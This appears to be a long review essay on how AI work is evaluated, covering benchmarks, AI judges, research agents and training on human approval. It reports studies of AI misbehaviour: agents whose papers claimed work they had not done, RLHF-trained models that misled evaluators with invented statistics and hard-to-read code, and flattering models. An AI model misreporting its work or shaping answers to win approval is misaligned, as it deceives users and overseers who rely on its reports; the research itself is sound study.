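The 17-point gap is also uncertain because the October round had only 11 tasks. If the gap between two models varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average gap over 11 tasks has a margin of error of about 13 points. With a standard deviation of 30, the margin is about 20 points, which is larger than the gap itself, so the whole gap could be due to the choice of tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, which has many more tasks but covers different work. Together, the two results suggest that the better model depends on the job.

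An overall index hides such differences even between subjects that software can grade. Lee splits Epoch's index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but trailed 164 to 167 in software engineering. The overall score would have misled someone choosing a model to write software.

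### AI systems as judges

Human graders are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly ask AI models to mark open-ended work. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) tested how closely AI judges agree with people. It used 631 speeches, 152 of them by human experts, that people had already rated from 1 to 5 in the blind test of IBM's Project Debater. The researchers gave 23 AI models almost the same instructions as the human raters and compared the two sets of scores in two ways.

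In the first test, a model replaced one human rater in a pair to see whether agreement fell. Some models agreed with a person as well as another person would, and Qwen-72B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, agreed slightly better. The second test compared each model's ranking of the speeches with the ranking from the average human scores. Larger models generally did better on this test, although OpenAI's o3, a strong model at the time, did poorly.

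The two measures can disagree because a judge can rank speeches correctly while giving scores that are too low. Qwen-72B gave the human experts' speeches about 4, as people did, but gave GPT-2's speeches about 1.5, almost two points lower than people did. Low scores like these don't matter in a contest that only picks the best speech, but they do if a speech must score above 3 to pass.

Sternlicht and colleagues then had GPT-4.1 write 152 new speeches, and the best judge from each of five model families scored them. All five rated GPT-4.1's speeches above the human experts'. Models from Anthropic and Meta were among the five, so a preference for their own company's writing cannot fully explain the ratings. But models from different companies are trained on similar text and may favor similar writing.

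Only AI judges rated the new speeches. Their rankings had matched human rankings on the original collection of clumsy automatic speeches and good human ones, where the better speech is often obvious. That collection had no polished AI prose, so the match does not show that the judges would agree with people about such prose. AI judges of short stories rated AI work much higher than human readers did, and Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work.

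Researchers can reduce some of the known faults of AI judges. They may favour whichever answer they read first, which can be checked by presenting each pair in both orders. They may also favour longer answers, which a word limit helps to control. Shared taste is harder to remove, and the best check is to have people grade a random sample of the same work, including some of the newest AI output.

### Checkable and open-ended work

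Contest and benchmark results largely agree in programming and mathematics. AI systems have set records on benchmarks in these subjects and have beaten the best human contestants on new problems. This agreement is good evidence of real ability because the two methods have different weaknesses. Leaked answers can explain a high benchmark score but not a win on unpublished contest problems. A contest with only 12 problems may happen to suit an AI system, but that luck cannot explain high scores on benchmarks with thousands of problems.

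The evidence is much less consistent for open-ended work, where someone must first decide what a good result would be. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They argue that most attempts to measure whether AI can automate AI research cover only verifiable tasks, and so omit the harder part.

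Their main evidence comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers. One question was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would a conference submission. Because the original findings were not yet public, the agent could not have seen them beforehand.

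The agents completed all the engineering without help, but their papers scored two and one out of six, and both authors rejected them. The agents tested their ideas on small, hand-picked datasets and gave up their most ambitious goals within the first ten hours. They spent less than half of their budget for model use. When AI reviewers criticised the work, the agents added caveats rather than redesigning the experiments.

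The graders may have been harsh because they had spent months on their own answers and knew that AI had written the papers. In experiments with fiction, an AI label lowered ratings by about 6%, but a penalty of that size would not reduce a publishable paper's score to one out of six. The small sample of two papers is a larger limitation.

*Into the Unknown* (Welleck, 2026) found similar weaknesses in a larger set of cases. Scientists at American national laboratories each supplied an unpublished idea for a follow-up to their own research, along with a list of conditions a good paper must meet. Nine agents wrote 15 papers each. None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they reported work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. A reviewer who saw only the finished paper could miss many of these faults.

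Some experts blame the software around the model more than the model. In Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), an account of the two-paper study from the publisher of *Nature*, they say the agent had too few guardrails and that stricter software would fix some of the problems. Kirgis and colleagues had partly tested this by repeating one of the tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. This makes it less likely that one particular setup caused the failures, but software designed for research might still do better.

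OpenAI reports more progress, with its agents completing 46% of research tasks that take people two to four hours, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). These are the company's own figures, and a bad early decision can do less damage in a task of a few hours than in a project of several weeks. The results also don't divide neatly between checkable and open-ended work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved checking training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for running trained models, although software can test whether such code works.

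Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe another case that only partly fits this pattern. They asked agents to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of that method's improvement. Software could measure the improvement, but the agents still had to think of a method. By contrast, AI systems have solved open problems in mathematics, where people can check the proofs. Checkable results seem to help AI most when the system can also test its attempts quickly and cheaply as it works.

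Part of the gap between benchmarks and open-ended tests comes from the scoring. In Epoch's October results, the same work met 65% of the rubric but passed no task. Benchmark scores are usually averages, while open-ended work is often scored on whether an expert would accept it. Comparing an average score with an acceptance rate makes the gap look wider than it is.

There is also little evidence yet that the gap is growing, because two papers graded at one time cannot show a trend. In Epoch's tests, the best model's score rose from 65% in October to 82% in November, which would be rapid progress if the tasks and rubrics were the same. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly with newer models, which could show a trend if the tasks stay equally hard and the graders apply the same standard.

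## What judges cannot see: limits of human evaluation

Software cannot mark most open-ended work, so people have to decide whether to accept it. A panel that cannot check the work can go wrong in three ways. Its members may lack the knowledge to notice a fault, as Nikon's microscopy panel did when it gave first prize to a video whose cilia looked wrong to a specialist. They may lack the time to check what they are told, like the people who heard dozens of claims in a short chat with the AI systems that out-persuaded elite debaters. Or they may mistake confident prose or complicated mathematics for quality.

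Organizers can add a specialist when judges lack knowledge and extend the deadline when they lack time. Neither change helps much when judges reward signs of quality rather than quality itself, because even an expert with a free week may prefer the idea that sounds more exciting.

### Research ideas before and after anyone tried them

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) compared research ideas from experts and AI in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* They paid 49 researchers to propose one project each on better ways to instruct language models, for example to reduce bias or factual errors. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 4,000 short ideas on each topic, dropped near-duplicates, expanded the rest and ranked them. A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small trial, experts who tried to tell which rewritten proposals came from AI were right only half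 the time.

The 79 blind reviewers gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. A second set of AI ideas, which one of the researchers picked by hand, scored 5.81. The AI ideas scored slightly lower for feasibility, but the difference could be due to chance. The human ideas may not have been the experts' best work, since 37 of the 49 experts came up with theirs on the spot.

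Reviewers spent about 32 minutes on each review and had no results to evaluate. Their overall scores correlated strongly with their scores for excitement (0.85) and novelty (0.73) but hardly at all with feasibility (0.10), so an exciting but infeasible proposal might have scored well.

In the follow-up study, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one randomly assigned idea. Humans had produced 19 of the ideas and AI had produced 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on a project and wrote a short paper about it. They could adjust details of the experiments but not the method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code without knowing whether the ideas came from humans or AI. The table gives the average scores of the 43 ideas before and after the researchers carried them out.

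| Score out of 10 | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures, erasing their early lead. They ended below the human ideas' scores, but with only 43 projects, that difference could be due to chance.

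This is a direct test of judging by appearance because both groups of reviewers were blind and scored the same ideas on the same main criteria. The main difference was that the second group could see the results. To score effectiveness, the first group had to predict how well a method would work, and some reviewers wrote that their score assumed the experiments would succeed. Reviewers praised one AI proposal for its plan to have native speakers rate a model's answers. The researcher who carried it out replaced the native speakers with an AI judge to save time and money, and a reviewer then criticised the lack of human ratings. Six AI projects and no human projects changed in this way, but leaving out all six did not alter the conclusions.

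Luck may explain part of the fall in the AI ideas' scores. The 24 AI ideas judged in the second round had scored 6.00 for effectiveness in the first, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas, while the 19 human ideas had scored slightly below the human average. If those differences came from generous or harsh first reviews, they would have disappeared in the second round. That could account for up to about two-fifths of how much further the AI ideas fell than the human ideas in effectiveness, and for less on the other measures.

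The fall in novelty scores is harder to explain, because trying an idea does not make it less new. Reviewers may have marked the AI ideas down for poor results, or they may have noticed resemblances to earlier work more easily in a full paper. Some evidence suggests that the first reviewers missed such resemblances. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, asked 13 experts to look for copying in 50 AI-written research documents. In 12 of them, the experts found a method that AI had paraphrased or largely borrowed from earlier papers, and the original authors agreed. Two of the 12 were among the four AI proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples. One of these used the term "resonance graph" for an existing paper's weighted adjacency matrix and otherwise matched that paper's method step by step.

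All 50 documents were AI-generated, so the study does not show that people copy less than AI does. Experts told to look for copying may also overestimate it, and in four cases the earlier papers' authors lowered the score considerably. But Si and colleagues' reviewers, who had similar expertise, missed the copied method when they were asked to score novelty rather than search for a source.

### Training on approval

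Mistaken approval does more damage when developers train AI systems on it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

Suppose a model is right half the time, and people approve 80% of its right answers and 50% of its wrong ones. Its approval rate is 65%. It could raise this to 75% by being right five times in six. It could also reach 75% without more right answers, if its wrong answers became convincing enough for people to approve 70% of them. Training on approval rewards both changes equally, so the model will tend to learn whichever is easier.

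*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two small models of the time. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers was correct. The other wrote programs, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether each one worked. Training barely changed how often the models were right but considerably changed the evaluators' verdicts.

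| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval, in points | Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | Share of wrong answers approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, public votes from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, ratings collected for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

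In the second row, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance. The trained reading model supported wrong answers with invented statistics and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its wrong programs could pass every test an evaluator thought of. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so they had not become careless.

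The experiment is weaker evidence about ordinary training than it first seemed. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, examined its code and found that it cut the reading passages short. In about 87% of cases, the model could not have worked out the answer from the remaining text. The reward model did not receive the passage, so it could score arguments only on how right they sounded. The original researchers replied that real evaluators cannot read everything either.

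Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training for the first row of the table with the full passages, a newer model and an instruction to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the test with human evaluators or rerun the other two versions. People did approve more wrong answers in the 2024 experiment, but the training that produced those answers was unusual. The closest parallel is a panel that judges a report without access to its evidence.

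There is better evidence that human ratings favour agreeable answers. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched a user's beliefs. Training on such preferences sometimes made models less truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had begun to flatter users too much. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on approval gives models an incentive to mislead, but they attribute the known cases in released products to feedback from users, not from hired raters.

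### When the human answer is wrong

Judges can also reject correct work. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in many areas of theoretical physics. Without AI, a world expert could solve a typical one in about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web access and tools for running programs, got the right final answer to 49 of them, for less than $3 each on average.

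Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the specialists who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the specialists' solutions, and each corrected solution agreed with Astra's. They could settle the matter because anyone with the right training can redo a calculation, but there is no similar way to show a juror that they rejected a good story.

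The rechecking began with disagreements between Astra and a specialist, so it could not reveal a mistake that both had made. Two people working separately rarely reach the same wrong number in a long calculation, but some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, so a shared mistake is possible.

Errors in an answer key matter more as AI systems improve. If a system gets 40% of problems wrong and the key is wrong on 6%, nearly all the disagreements between them come from the system's errors. If the system gets only 2% wrong, about three in four come from errors in the key. A perfect system would score 94% against a key with three wrong answers out of 50, and a worse system that repeated the specialists' mistakes in the key could score higher.

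Developers who train a model on such verdicts pass both kinds of error on to it. If raters approve a wrong answer, the model learns to produce more like it, and if they reject a right one, it learns to avoid the method that worked or to give the answer the rater expects. People who supervise AI agents may make similar errors, allowing a harmful plan that looks sensible or blocking a good one they do not understand. Being stricter reduces the first error but increases the second. Better checking can reduce both, but adding more judges does not correct an error they all share.

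### Waiting for the outcome

Si and colleagues' second experiment used the most obvious remedy, which is to carry out the ideas. They paid each researcher $20 an hour and a $600 bonus, or about $2,700 for a typical project, compared with $25 for a review of a written proposal. The result also reflects the skill of whoever did the work, as *IdeaScientist* (2026) points out, so one failed project does not prove that its idea was bad. Random assignment evens out these differences in skill across many projects.

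Automation makes trials easier to run. *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation* (2026) describes later work in which software carried out ideas for training language models. A search guided by the results beat the existing methods it was compared with, but models trained on the results could produce less varied ideas. This approach works for experiments that finish quickly and produce a number, so it is little use for a school reform whose effects take ten years to appear.

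Predicting an experiment's outcome takes fewer resources than running it. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked experts which of two published ideas had performed better in experiments. The majority vote of five experts was right on only 22 of 45 pairs. Individual experts agreed with their panel's majority 75% of the time, not much more than the 69% expected if all five had guessed at random. Complicated mathematics often misled them into choosing the worse idea.

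The researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs and let it search older papers. The trained system was right on 29 of the same 45 pairs and on 77% of a larger set of 1,585, while models without this training did little better than chance. On 33 pairs from Si and colleagues' unpublished projects, it was right 21 times, and guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time. The evidence is weakest for new ideas, where predictions would be most useful. Predictions are also still judgements made in advance. If developers rewarded a model for writing ideas that were predicted to do well, it could learn to write ideas that the predictor rates highly whether or not they work, just as a model can learn to produce whatever human raters prefer.

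*RLHS* (2025) proposes showing people a simulation of an answer's consequences before they give feedback. This can help only as far as the simulation is accurate.

### Machine-checked proofs

In mathematics, a computer can check a whole argument if the theorem and its proof are written in a formal language. A program such as Lean confirms that every step follows from the axioms or earlier steps. Persuasive writing has no effect on the program, and it checks the thousandth step as strictly as the first. Chandra and colleagues mention AI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Problems, which OpenAI released in September 2026 with a formal proof. Mathematicians can know that this proof is valid without being able to follow it.

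People still have to check that the formal statement of the theorem expresses the problem they care about. A mistake in one definition could turn a hard problem into an easy one. Checking the statement is usually much less work than checking the proof, because the statement is far shorter.

A proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem is worth proving. Physicists also have to choose a question and turn it into a calculation before there is anything to check. In Chandra and colleagues' experience, AI agents are not yet good at this and tend to propose problems about details that a person might find uninteresting. Most contest entries, such as short stories and photographs, contain no formal statement that a proof checker could verify.

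### Splitting work into checkable parts

Judges who can't assess a whole piece of work may be able to check it in parts. Chandra and colleagues did something similar when they asked for numbers instead of formulas. A formula is hard to compare with an answer key because it can take many forms, but software can compare two numbers immediately. With numerical answers, though, two of the questions turned out to allow more than one convention, so the researchers had to accept several answers. They also describe an agent that made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest, though a check on the first step would have caught it.

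Judges who check only parts of a piece of work can miss faults in the whole. In the 2024 programming experiment, people judged programs with a few simple tests of their own, while the official collection had an average of 34 tests per problem. One wrong program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 27% of the official ones. When the researchers rewarded models for correctness instead of predicted approval, the models were right more often, and their wrong answers misled people far less.

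Copied work can be harder to detect when the judge must first find the source. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o rewrite 480 existing papers as disguised proposals. Given a proposal and its source, two language models recognised the match about 89% of the time. When they had to find the source with a search tool, they succeeded 51% and 69% of the time. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism checker, detected no copying in the 36 of these proposals it was given.

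Judges can see other faults only by comparing many works. Si and colleagues' system wrote 4,000 ideas on each topic, but only about 200 of them were distinct. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes that a judge who scores ideas one at a time cannot discover this repetition, even if every score is fair.

### AI-assisted judges

AI can help judges by pointing to something they can check for themselves. Astra's answers led physicists to find errors in their own solutions, and an automated analysis found the two questions with unclear conventions. In the debate experiments described earlier, human judges chose correct answers more often when two AI debaters argued opposite sides.

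AI verdicts have been less reliable than this kind of help. In Si and colleagues' 2024 study, two halves of the human reviewers agreed on which ideas were good and which were bad 56% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The best AI judge agreed with the human scores 53% of the time. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested AI judges on 1,381 research ideas that experts had already assessed. The AI judges' reasons were much like the experts', but their scores differed considerably, so a sensible explanation is poor evidence that an AI judge's score is right. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research in which AI reviewers of papers focused too much on technical validity and too little on novelty. Newer models may do better.

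A second judge is most useful when it makes different mistakes from the first. If a person and an AI each miss 30% of faults, together they miss 9% if their misses are independent, but still 30% if they miss the same faults. AI assistants may share the weaknesses of the work they check, especially if another language model wrote it.

Researchers have also tried to detect deception from a model's internal activity. One method almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model trained to write them. A similar method did little better than chance when Wen, Zhong and colleagues applied it to their own programming model. Success at finding planted flaws is thus weak evidence that a method will find flaws that arise by accident.

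### When the audience's response is the aim

These problems may matter much less in fiction. If a story is meant to move its readers, and readers who do not know its source are moved, it has succeeded. General readers who preferred ChatGPT's poems to those of famous poets may have had undemanding taste, but they weren't wrong about which poems they liked. An experiment can show that a promising research idea does not work, but on this view a reader's blind preference is itself the outcome, so no later test can show that it was mistaken.

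This is a good reply about enjoyment, but judges of fiction often claim more than that. Calling a poem original is a claim about other poems, and a juror who has not read them can be wrong. Gupta and Pruthi cite research that found substantial word-for-word matches between language models' writing and text on the web. Jurors also choose on behalf of readers whose tastes may differ from theirs, as the disagreement between MFA-trained writers and general readers showed.

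A single vote also records only a reader's first response, and the reader may think less of the story later. If developers train models on first responses, the models will get better at writing stories that make a good first impression, whether or not readers still think well of them later. A magazine could test for this by asking readers a month later which stories they remember and would read again.
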